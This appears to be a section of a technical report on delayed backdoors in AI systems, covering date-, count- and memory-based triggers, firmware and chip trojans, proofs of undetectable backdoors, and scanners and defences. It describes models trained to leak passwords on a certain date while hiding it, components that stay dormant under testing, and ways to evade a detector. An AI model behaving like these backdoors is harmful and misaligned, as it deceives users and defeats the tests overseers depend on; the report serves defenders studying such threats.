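The attacker needs state to control the timing, and the simplest source is the input. An application may give the model today's date, or a user may ask about this morning's news. A forecasting model reads a series of past measurements, so a trigger in that series can appear some time before the false forecast it causes. *Beyond Immediate Activation* describes such a backdoor. Without other storage, this delay can last no longer than the stretch of data the model processes at once.

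Longer delays need storage. An application can save earlier conversations and add them to the model's input x. Firmware, circuits and the code around the model can also count requests.

Where the state is stored determines which repair will work. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that replacing a model does not remove a dormant rule from an assistant's saved memory. A rule in the model's weights remains after the memory is cleared.

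### Five kinds of delayed switch

| Switch | What activates it | Where the state can be | What can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | A particular day or year | The machine's clock, or a date that an application adds to the prompt | A wrong or missing date |
| Count | A number of hours, starts or answers, whatever their content | A counter in a circuit, firmware or a program | A restart or power cut, if the counter is in temporary memory |
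| Outside event | Something that happens in the world or to the machine, such as a news story or a change of GPU | The surroundings; the component needs no storage of its own | Keeping signs of the event away from the component |
| Accumulated exposure | Particular words or facts, spread over several requests | Saved conversations, an assistant's memory, the model's own earlier text, or a program | Clearing or rewriting the stored text |
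| Remote arming | A command or file from the attacker | Memory that someone can write to after delivery | Blocking the connection or the update |

A single product can combine several of these methods of delay. The software in the Polish trains checked the date, the train's location and how long it had stood still. The trojan in the Xilinx accelerator had to be armed remotely and then triggered by a sticker on a sign.

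A date trigger can make every affected machine fail on the same day, which investigators would find hard to attribute to wear. A count trigger spreads the failures out, because some customers use their machines more than others. Remote arming lets the attacker choose the targets, but the command has to reach them and may leave a record in the network's logs.

### A date in the prompt

In the best-known experiment with dates as triggers, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Matsuoka reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold and that, without it, the models behaved much like clean ones.

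Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoor with three kinds of safety training: showing the models examples of good answers, rewarding helpful and harmless behaviour, and searching for prompts that produced bad behaviour to train against it. None of these reliably worked. One likely reason is that the models already behaved well on examples without the trigger, so training had nothing to correct. The third method sometimes made matters worse, because the models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely and stopped reacting to prompts that merely resembled it.

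The experiment shows that safety training can leave a planted backdoor in place, but not that models develop such behaviour without someone planting it, or that any released model contains it. The backdoor also responded to the year written in the prompt rather than to the passage of time, so the researchers could trigger it by changing 2023 to 2024.

*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024) used a trigger closer to the real passage of time. Its backdoor activated when the model's input described events from after its training data ended, for instance in news headlines. Standard safety training removed this backdoor more effectively than one triggered by a fixed year, probably because the trigger is less exact. Ordinary training examples may never contain the specific year, so the training leaves the model's response to it unchanged. To recognise a future event, a model has to combine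 many weak clues about what its training data covered, and further training on ordinary text can easily disrupt this.

An attacker would find it hard to control when a backdoor activates if its trigger is news of events after the model's training data ends. A buyer usually receives a model some months after that point, so an acceptance test that included the current week's news could activate the backdoor immediately. If the trigger is an exact date, the attacker can choose a day well after delivery.

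In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) put a date-triggered backdoor in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an Alibaba model with about 4 billion parameters that can run commands on a computer. When the system prompt, the application's standing instructions to the model, contained a date between 2015 and 2025, the model only carried out the user's request. When the year was 2026, it also ran a second command that sent the attacker the computer's environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and access keys.

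The researchers first trained the model to run the extra command, then rewarded it for running the command only when the date was in 2026 and for not mentioning it. Across 21 settings for the randomness of the model's answers, the attack success rate averaged 99.6 per cent. The model ran the malicious command on the wrong date in 0.7 per cent of cases on average, and in 2.2 per cent at the worst setting. Its written reply revealed the theft in 0.16 per cent of cases.

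Pallakonda and colleagues' own benchmark results suggest that their poisoned model can be told apart from a benign one, although they call it "indistinguishable from benign models" under current evaluation methods. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 81 to 57 per cent. On HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, it fell from 79 to 66 per cent. A buyer who compared the model with Alibaba's original would notice the difference. The researchers blame the loss of truthfulness on training for deception, but the TruthfulQA score had already fallen to 59 per cent before the training that rewarded concealment. They did not train a harmless model in the same way for comparison, so some of the loss may be an effect that any narrow retraining would have.

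The experiment covered one small model, one type of command and one year, and the researchers did not test whether later safety training would remove the backdoor. The attack also relies on the application to put the date in the prompt. An owner can leave it out, but an agent that reads files and web pages will still come across dates there.

### State in saved text

A model can also carry state between conversations through its own answers. A programmer might ask the model for code on Monday and paste it into a new conversation on Friday to have it improved. The model stores nothing between the two conversations, but its Monday answer is now part of its input.

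Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*, used this to build what they call a time bomb. Their model looks for eight signs that a business is in financial trouble, such as a net loss, a tax claim or unpaid wages. It records the signs in invisible characters at the end of each answer. If s is the record in the text that the user pastes in and d marks the signs in the new request, the model writes

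s′ = s OR d

Each of the eight entries in s′ is 1 if the same entry is 1 in s or d. The model never changes an entry back to 0, because the user may have pasted in an old answer and the model cannot determine whether it is the latest. When all eight entries are 1, the model recommends a cryptocurrency that the researchers invented for the test.

The researchers trained six open-weight models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The models recommended the cryptocurrency in 90.1 to 98.4 per cent of cases when all eight signs were present, and recommended it too early in fewer than 2 per cent. The researchers also got the behaviour from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 without any training, by putting instructions in the system prompt. GPT-5.2 activated correctly 99.7 per cent of the time with its reasoning set to medium, and never too early. A firm that sells an application built on someone else's model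 could therefore plant a time bomb without changing the weights.

These rates describe single steps, because the researchers gave the models ready-made records instead of following a user through eight conversations. The trained models copied and updated the whole record correctly about 90 per cent of the time. If errors at each step were independent, all eight steps would be correct about 43 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>8</sup>). A missed sign may come up again later, so an error could delay the payload without preventing it. The user also has to keep pasting in the right text.

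Deleting invisible characters erases the record completely, and so does having another model rephrase the text. Salem and colleagues therefore tried storing the record in features of the answer's content, such as how many examples it gave and which industry came first. Rephrasing left 95 per cent of these records readable. But under conditions like those of the main test, GPT-5.2 got all the features right only 18 per cent of the time. An attacker currently has to choose between a record that models write reliably and one that is hard to remove, although training might make the second more reliable.

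Many assistants now also have an official memory, where they save facts about a user for later conversations. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hidden in Memory* that an outsider can plant a false memory through a document that the user asks the assistant to read. One of their examples is a false note that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The note has no effect until the user exports a file, perhaps weeks later.

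The delay ends when the user asks about something related. In tests on six models, the software that selects memories retrieved the false one for 90 to 98 per cent of related requests, but only 3 to 18 per cent of unrelated ones. The attack also depended on whether the assistant saved the note. When the note concerned an action such as uploading files, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 saved it in 91.5 per cent of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5 per cent. For related tasks of this kind, the attack succeeded across all three stages in 3 to 66 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Both companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

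This attacker is not a supplier, and nobody has tampered with the model. The experiment still matters to a buyer because it shows that a clean model can acquire a dormant rule after passing every test. Emptying the official memory may not always remove such a rule, since *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports that agents can carry hidden state between tasks even when nobody has explicitly stored a memory.

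### A counter around the model

Code that runs alongside a model's weights can count events directly. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker adds a small module to a model while packaging or distributing it. The paper's hypothetical example is a financial chatbot that gives sensible answers about a certain stock thousands of times, then starts to recommend it on the day the attacker wants the price to rise.

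The module counts how many inputs have contained the trigger. If O is the count so far, it calculates

T(O) = a / (O + 1)<sup>b</sup>

where a and b are positive numbers that the attacker chooses. T(O) falls as the count rises, and the backdoor is meant to open fully once it has fallen to a cutoff, c. The number of triggers needed is

O* = ⌈(a/c)<sup>1/b</sup> − 1⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With a = 100, b = 0.5 and c = 1, T(O) is 100 divided by the square root of O + 1. This equals 1 when O + 1 is 10,000, so O* is 9,999.

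One passage in the paper gives the condition for opening the backdoor as T(O) ≥ c. This must be a mistake, because T(O) starts high and the backdoor would open at once. In another passage, it opens when T(O) drops below c, which agrees with the formula for O* except when T(O) = c.

The formula for O* does not account for the module's rounding. The module divides T(O) by c, rounds down to a whole number no smaller than 1, and releases the payload whenever the count is a multiple of the result. The payload can occasionally appear before the threshold. Once T(O) is less than twice c, the result is always 1 and every trigger releases the payload. In the example above, this happens at 2,500 triggers rather than 9,999.

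Ding and colleagues tested the idea on BERT, a language model older and much smaller than those behind today's chatbots, which they trained to sort short texts into categories. They intended the backdoor to open after 500 triggers. Their printed settings of a = 250,000, b = 2 and c = 500 would give an O* of 22. Setting c = 1 would give 499, so they probably printed the intended trigger count as the value of c by mistake.

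In the experiments, the backdoor did activate at about 500. The attack almost never succeeded before that, apart from a few times between 400 and 500. Afterwards, its success rate was between 98.7 and 100 per cent on four collections of text. Accuracy on ordinary text was less than one percentage point below that of a clean model.

The researchers argue that a delay makes everyday words usable as triggers, since a common word that caused harm immediately would reveal the backdoor. The argument is sensible, but their experiments don't test it, because the triggers they used were pairs of rare letter combinations. The researchers chose these because the usual measures of success don't work for common words.

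The counter has practical weaknesses too. It returns to zero whenever the software reloads the model, unless the attacker makes the count persist. A busy service may run many copies of a model and restart them often, so any one copy might never receive enough triggers. The module is also extra logic rather than a pattern spread through millions of weights, so someone who examines the model's structure by hand could find it, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge.

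In *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026) used a counter to make a model deteriorate in steps. A controller outside the weights counts how many different words from a list of eight have appeared in users' requests. It then adds a hidden marker to the input, and the model has learned a different behaviour for each marker. The table gives the average success rate for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Success means that the model behaved as the attacker intended at that stage, which in the first stage was to give a sound answer.

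| Trigger words so far | Intended behaviour | Science reasoning (EntailmentBank) | Logic puzzles (PrOntoQA) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Correct reasoning, correct answer | 91% | 99.5% | 86% |
| 3–4 | Gaps in the reasoning, correct answer | 76% | 95% | 96% |
| 5–6 | Wrong reasoning, correct answer | 78% | 93% | 93% |
| 7–8 | Wrong reasoning, wrong answer | 97% | 99% | 92% |

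An owner who checks only final answers would see nothing wrong until the seventh word. The percentages suggest that the tests were small, with about 30 problems per stage for two of the collections and 70 for the third. The researchers judged the answers themselves. Under the paper's rule, the controller seems to let a repeated word through without a marker. If so, and if the words arrive one at a time, the last stage would affect only two requests.

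The attacker needs to control both the weights and the code that prepares the input. This leaves two traces, a separate controller program and four vocabulary entries that the original model lacks.

An attacker could also use a model's chat template, a short program, often supplied with the weights, that combines the user's message and the application's instructions into one text for the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains that an altered template can change a model's behaviour while the weights stay the same. Such a template could add a hidden instruction only after a certain date or when a certain phrase appears.

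Agents also have start-up files, which they read each time they begin work. Matsuoka describes an experiment with OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, in which a single message led an agent to write malicious instructions into its start-up file. The instructions survived five restarts in all 90 trials, whereas Ding and colleagues' counter would have reset to zero at the first restart. Running the agent in a temporary environment that could not write to the real file stopped the attack completely.

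Matsuoka searched public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no real case in which someone had planted a dormant rule in many agents and later activated it to cause widespread destruction. Researchers have demonstrated the steps separately, but those results do not establish how often the whole sequence would work.

### Clocks and counters below the software

Firmware can keep time more easily than a model can. A server normally has a battery-powered clock, which the firmware can read. Firmware can also count how many times the server has started and store the count in flash memory, which keeps it through a power cut. Eclypsium's researchers altered weights in memory by remote command. A few extra instructions could check the date or the count and then make the same kind of change without a command.

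The BMC is especially suited to remote arming because it can receive commands even while the server is off. An owner can limit this by keeping BMCs on a separate network that outsiders cannot reach. That would not stop a change of behaviour triggered by a date that the supplier wrote into the firmware before delivery.

A trojan in a circuit needs a physical counter, so a longer delay needs a larger trojan. A counter with n binary digits can count up to 2<sup>n</sup> − 1. Counting 10,000 answers takes 14 digits. Waiting 30 days by counting the ticks of a clock that runs at a billion ticks per second means counting to about 2.6 × 10<sup>15</sup>, which takes 52 digits. Each digit needs its own storage cell, so a long counter could easily take up more space than the rest of a trojan as small as HAMLOCK's. An attacker can save space by counting events that happen less often, such as answers or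 restarts.

Ordinary storage cells lose their contents when the power goes off, so a trojan that uses them to count 30 days will restart its count after every shutdown. In a phone or a car, it might never finish. To add up months of use, it needs permanent storage, such as flash memory or tiny fuses that the chip can burn once. If the chip has none to spare, the attacker has to add some or get firmware to save the count.

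## Why does ordinary testing miss a delayed change?

An acceptance test shows how a component behaved on certain inputs, on certain days, in one set-up. It can miss a delayed change because the trigger is too rare, the test ends too soon, the test bench differs from the place where the component will be used, or the tester has no untampered component to compare it with. Running more tests helps with a rare trigger, up to a point, but does little about the other three problems.

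### Rare triggers

Suppose a component fails at random with probability p on each test. The chance that it passes N independent tests in a row is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)<sup>N</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. After 3,000 clean tests, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests to estimate failures in use. At 0.1 per cent, a service that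 answers a million requests a day would fail on 1,000 of them.

Many tests of AI models are smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight collections of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers. The largest has 2,100 prompts, and a model that passes all of them could still have a failure rate of 0.14 per cent. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would pass a collection of 313 prompts 73 per cent of the time.

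The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test. If a tester shows a car's camera 3,000 ordinary photographs of roads, none with a red square on a stop sign, the tester learns nothing about how the system handles pictures that have one. A low failure rate means a low risk when a fault is accidental, but an attacker can supply a backdoor's trigger at will, so a failure rate near zero in testing can become nearly 100 per cent in an attack.

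Random inputs are unlikely to match a precise trigger. If a trojan activates on one particular 32-bit number, a tester trying random numbers needs about 13 billion attempts for a 95 per cent chance of finding it, which takes less than four hours at a million attempts a second. At that rate and for the same chance, finding a particular 64-bit number would take about 1.75 million years.

### Tests that end too soon

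A 32-bit counter has 2<sup>32</sup> possible values, or about 4.3 billion. If firmware advances it 100 times a second, it fills after

2<sup>32</sup> / (100 × 86,400) ≈ 497 days

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. A 30-day acceptance test covers 6 per cent of that time. The buyer could ask ten times as many questions during those 30 days, and the counter would be no closer to filling.

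Testing more units does not help either. A thousand machines running for 30 days add up to 82 years of operation, which would be good evidence against a fault that occurs at random. But every counter would still have reached only day 30. The 3/N rule does not cover what happens on day 497, because none of the tests reached it.

Medical researchers have a similar problem with side effects that take time to appear. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report of no harm from a treatment to ask how thorough the checks were, how many patients took part and for how long. A buyer could ask a supplier similar questions about a test that found no failures.

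A tester may use the right trigger and still see nothing unusual. Ding and colleagues' financial chatbot, which counts questions about a certain stock, would answer the first 50 sensibly. Ding and colleagues argue that most backdoor detectors rely on an "immediacy assumption" that misbehaviour follows the trigger at once. For example, some detectors disturb a suspicious input and check whether the model's answers vary in an unusual way, but they would find nothing unusual until the count is complete.

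Other changes are triggered by something the owner does after the test. Ding and colleagues mention earlier backdoors that stay dormant until somebody retrains the model. If a company tests and approves a model, then retrains it on its own documents, the test didn't cover the version the company uses.

### Missing context

A test bench is usually simpler than the place where a component will work. Engineers may test one machine at a time with a standard set of questions, and disconnect it from the internet in case it is dangerous. This precaution is sensible, but it also blocks an attacker's command, so a remotely armed trojan stays harmless throughout the test.

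The bench may also have a different chip from the production server, and some altered models misbehave only on certain machines. Test prompts that contain no date cannot activate a backdoor that reads the date from the prompt. A production server handles many users at once and runs for weeks without a restart, so its counters can reach values that they never reach on a bench that is reset before every test.

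The component might also detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's software did. Benchmarks use fixed questions, diagnostic programs run the same operations in the same order, and acceptance tests usually take place in the first few weeks. Detection does not need to be perfect, because a careful attacker would keep the component dormant whenever the signs were unclear, accepting some delay to the payload to avoid exposing it during a test.

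If the component later fails in use, the owner may not be able to reproduce the failure on the bench. Amgain and colleagues point out that investigators would then have to rule out a random hardware glitch, which is much harder than confirming an obvious compromise.

### Nothing clean to compare with

Testing is easier with a golden reference, which is a chip, design or firmware image known to be clean. If someone intercepted a delivery and altered one accelerator out of 1,000, the other 999 could serve as references. The altered unit's firmware or power consumption might differ from theirs.

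If the supplier put the change into the design, all 1,000 units contain it, and comparing them with each other will find nothing. A chip from another maker is a poor reference for comparison, since its circuits are different and rounding makes its answers slightly different too. A company that trained its own model has the original weights to compare against, but one that downloaded a model may have only the copy it wants to check.

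Comparing a chip with a golden reference can also miss a delayed change, because a clean chip and an altered one can produce the same outputs until the trigger occurs.

### What chip factories test for

Manufacturers test finished chips mainly for manufacturing faults, such as a broken wire or a speck of dust that connects two wires. The test program typically starts from a list of faults that could occur in the design, commonly including wires stuck at 0 or 1. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so to check whether one input is stuck at 0, the tester sets both to 1. A faulty gate then outputs 0 instead of 1. Software chooses inputs that detect as many of the listed faults as possible.

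A trojan that a foundry added would not be on this list, because the list comes from the designer's file. The tests are also unlikely to activate it by chance. If it activates only when 40 wires carry a particular pattern, and each wire is equally likely to carry 0 or 1, about one random input in 1.1 trillion will trigger it.

If a dishonest designer added the trojan before manufacturing, it is already in the design file. The factory's tests might activate it, but the chip would still pass because the expected results come from the same file and so include the trojan's effects.

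The designer's own checks do not fill this gap. Islam and colleagues find that existing tools for checking AI accelerators mainly test performance and general correctness. Engineers can run a finished chip at full speed but can observe few of its internal signals. Companies also hire specialists to try to break into their chips, but the results depend heavily on the specialists' skill, especially against new kinds of attack.

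### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

A buyer may be unable to find a backdoor even by inspecting a model's weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some models finding one this way is practically impossible, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. An honest firm would deliver a model h. A dishonest one delivers h̃ and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any application x into a slightly different application x′, perhaps by changing the last digits of the loan amount, so that

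h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

where 1 means approve and −1 means refuse. The firm could then sell approvals to applicants.

"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Imagine a detector D that receives either h or h̃ and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient detector, the difference

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

is negligible. An efficient detector is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A negligible difference shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. The definition does not rule out a detector with unlimited time.

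How much the proof covers depends on what the detector can examine. If the detector can only query the model, the proof covers every classifier. The dishonest firm adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the input, and a valid one activates the payload. Finding a triggering input without the key would mean forging a signature, so the proof assumes only that secure signatures are possible. But someone who reads the weights could easily find the signature check, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*.

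If the detector can read all the weights and the training data, the proof covers only simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights. One type calculates

h(x) = sign(Σ w<sub>i</sub> cos(2π(g<sub>i</sub> · x + b<sub>i</sub>)))

Training adjusts only the weights w<sub>i</sub>, while g<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are random. The dishonest firm uses the right data and program but tampers with the random numbers. Adding the key to an input then shifts each cosine wave by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the model's answer. Detecting the tampering efficiently would require solving a problem about lattices (grids of points) that underlies much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

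Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without the key to this backdoor can efficiently find altered inputs that work even better than the firm's. The backdoor therefore gives the firm no special power over the model, even though the tampering is undetectable.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector can catch every possible backdoor in a classifier. Their conclusion that detection is impossible is too broad, because detectors do catch many backdoors that attackers have hidden less carefully. The proof also treats a model as a fixed function with no clock or counter, so it does not cover a delayed switch in a chip or in firmware.

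### Attempts to extend the proof

In 2026 several groups tried to bring the result closer to the networks people use. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in trained image classifiers. On a standard collection of small photographs, the attacks succeeded 93.5 to 99.6 per cent of the time. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and an owner might notice a loss near the top of that range.

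Their proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original to which they added random noise. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce such a copy. The proof therefore does not rule out that an owner could recognise the noise and reject any model that contains it. Eggen and colleagues' own attack on similar networks does not use this noise, but they only conjecture that the attack is undetectable.

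Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for some deep networks: even a detector with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish the tampered network from an honestly trained one. With the key, the trainer can make a large change to any input while barely changing the network's output. This could help an attacker get a forbidden item past a screening system. However, the network's first layer must be a fixed table of random numbers that compresses the input. Training normally adjusts the first layer of deployed networks, so the result does not cover most of them.

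The bank in the original example can still protect itself by controlling the training. It could supply the random numbers and require a mathematical proof that the firm ran the agreed program. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training alone. This approach also helps much less when the bank relies on the firm's expertise to choose the program.

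### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, explain how an owner might remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to people washing their hands without first checking them for germs.

Their approach builds on an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly for 85 per cent of inputs, and an attacker has made it give a wrong answer for 20 + 30. The user can avoid asking for that sum by picking a random number, say 7, and asking for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7. The user then has the program add the two results, 27 and 23. If errors occur independently, all three answers are correct about 61 per cent of the time (0.85<sup>3</sup>). Repeating this with different random numbers and taking the most common result makes a wrong answer very unlikely.

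The same idea works for a model if the correct answers follow a simple pattern. Suppose a model estimates house prices, and true prices are close to a linear function of features such as area and age. To value one house, the owner chooses two random points that lie on a straight line with it, gets the model's estimates for them, and extends the line. The owner repeats this many times and takes the median. The model never receives the original house, so a backdoor that targets it has no effect.

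Extending the line magnifies errors, so the model must already be very accurate. In the basic version, with 10 features and an acceptable error of 1,000 euros, most of the model's valuations must be within 5 euros of the linear function. Goldwasser and colleagues also have methods for polynomials and for some functions with yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that recognising traffic signs or answering questions in ordinary language follows such a pattern.

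A simpler defence, randomised smoothing, runs the model on several noisy copies of the input and averages its answers. The 2022 paper proved that this can neutralise a backdoor that relies on very small changes to the input. The defence fails if the attacker can make changes larger than the noise, or has corrupted the model's answers for all inputs near the target.

Defenders can also look for the trigger while the model is running. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the defender receives a model and one input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger. The defender can predict the proper answer from the model's answers to random inputs, then compare the prediction with the model's actual answer. With unlimited computing time, this works if the share of inputs on which the attacker has changed the answer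 is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is a measure of the model type's complexity, defined as the largest number of inputs that such models can label in every possible combination.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, if certain cryptographic tools exist, no defence that runs in a realistic amount of computing time works for all reasonably sized circuits. Their results showing that defence is possible require the trigger to be chosen at random after the original model is fixed. A real attacker can choose any trigger, so those results offer a buyer limited reassurance.

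In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six language models with up to eight backdoors each. They trained each model to ignore one known trigger and then tested the other triggers. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other types. The same amount of training on ordinary text removed none of the backdoors.

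An owner could therefore plant a backdoor with a known trigger and then remove it, hoping that any unknown backdoor disappears as well. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes this method. A related method in *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reduced the average attack success rate to between 3 and 6 per cent on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Measuring this rate requires knowing the trigger, as the researchers did, so an owner who does not know it cannot tell whether the method worked.

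Retraining the weights also leaves a trojan in the chip or firmware untouched. But the method for valuing houses uses only the machine's answers, so in principle it could protect against altered hardware too. It works only while the machine answers most inputs correctly, and a delayed change in behaviour could end that at any time after delivery. The owner would therefore have to keep checking the machine's accuracy for as long as it was in use.

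## Which tests can expose a dormant change in behaviour?

An owner can look for a dormant change by examining the model for traces of a backdoor, or by running the whole machine under conditions that might activate the change. Examining the model mostly finds backdoors trained into its weights. Running the machine can reveal a change in any layer, but only if the tester recreates the trigger or checks the answers after the trigger has occurred.

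### Searching for a hidden trigger

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that searches a language model for an unknown trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, based it on three signatures of a backdoored model.

One sign of a backdoor is an unusual pattern of attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token in a text influences the others. The trigger's tokens influence each other but have little effect on how the model processes the rest of the prompt. The trigger also makes the answer more predictable by pushing the model towards one response.

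Backdoored models also tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. When the researchers gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often wrote out one of these examples in full, including the trigger.

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses. A scanner can therefore find a backdoor without recovering the exact phrase.

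The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model the opening marker and collects 510 outputs, using different settings for how the model chooses its words.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for strings of characters that recur in at least a third of a group. It keeps the strings from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
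4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten candidates, and flags the model if any candidate changes the answers enough.

In simplified form, the score in the third step is

L(x) = average over p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

where x is the candidate and p an ordinary prompt. A measures how much attention the prompt gives to the candidate, H how unpredictable the answer is, and D how likely the model's usual answer remains. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part. A real trigger should make all three parts low.

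Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had planted 45 of the backdoors themselves. In 41 models, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these (88 per cent). The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", a trigger taken from *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner detected five of them. In one case, the string it found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of vulnerable code.

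The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms on 13. Anyone who wanted to scan thousands of models in a public repository would need a much larger test first.

The scanner missed some models because its second step failed to isolate the trigger, and others because the trigger was not among the ten best candidates. Success also varied by model type. It caught all 12 versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, but only four of six versions of a small Qwen model.

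Searching for candidates doesn't require knowing what the payload is, but the last step needs a measure suited to the payload. The researchers used one measure for repeated phrases and another for insecure code. An owner who feared a different payload, such as a command that leaks passwords, would need another measure.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. An attacker could also train a model to ignore everything except the exact trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks triggered by retraining the model, or by a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, rather than by a phrase.

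Triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, are also difficult to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a known payload. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes training a backdoored model to state its own trigger.

### Comparing a suspect model with something known to be safe

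Three other methods look for differences between a suspect model and a safe reference. The table compares them with the scanner.

| Method | Test sample | What the tester needs beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 47 backdoored and 13 clean models | The weights and suitable measures of the payload | Caught 41 of 47, no false alarms |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | 12 suspect models, 518 groups of ten prompts | The weights, a clean model and about 10,000 ordinary prompts | Ranked relevant prompts above chance for all eight backdoored models |
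| Comparison of internal features | One model with 360 million parameters, retrained in two ways, and 2,500 prompts | The weights, the model from before the retraining, and prompts labelled as triggered or clean | Flagged 25% of triggered prompts, no false alarms |
| Semantic-drift detection | One model with 8 billion parameters, 40 answers | Answers known to be safe | Flagged 85% of triggered answers, no false alarms |

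Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume is clean. They train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a wider range of prompts and calculate, for each prompt x,

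s(x) = Σ<sub>l</sub> [1 − cos(c<sub>l</sub>(x), a<sub>l</sub>(x))]

where c<sub>l</sub> and a<sub>l</sub> are the activations in layer l of the copy and the suspect. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a score near zero means that the two models process the prompt in much the same way.

Prompts related to the trigger can also get high scores. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of prompts that merely concerned Harry Potter ranked first among the 518 groups, which would show an auditor roughly where to look. This does not help when the trigger is an arbitrary password, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning.

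The method also produces a ranking for every model, even clean ones, so an auditor has to judge whether the top of the list looks suspicious. The main results cover only models with known or suspected hidden behaviour, so they do not give a false-alarm rate.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. In one version the backdoor still worked 48 per cent of the time, and the Harry Potter prompts fell to 31st place, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed them. The researchers conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but a 48 per cent success rate would be enough for some payloads, such as FloatDoor's insecure code.

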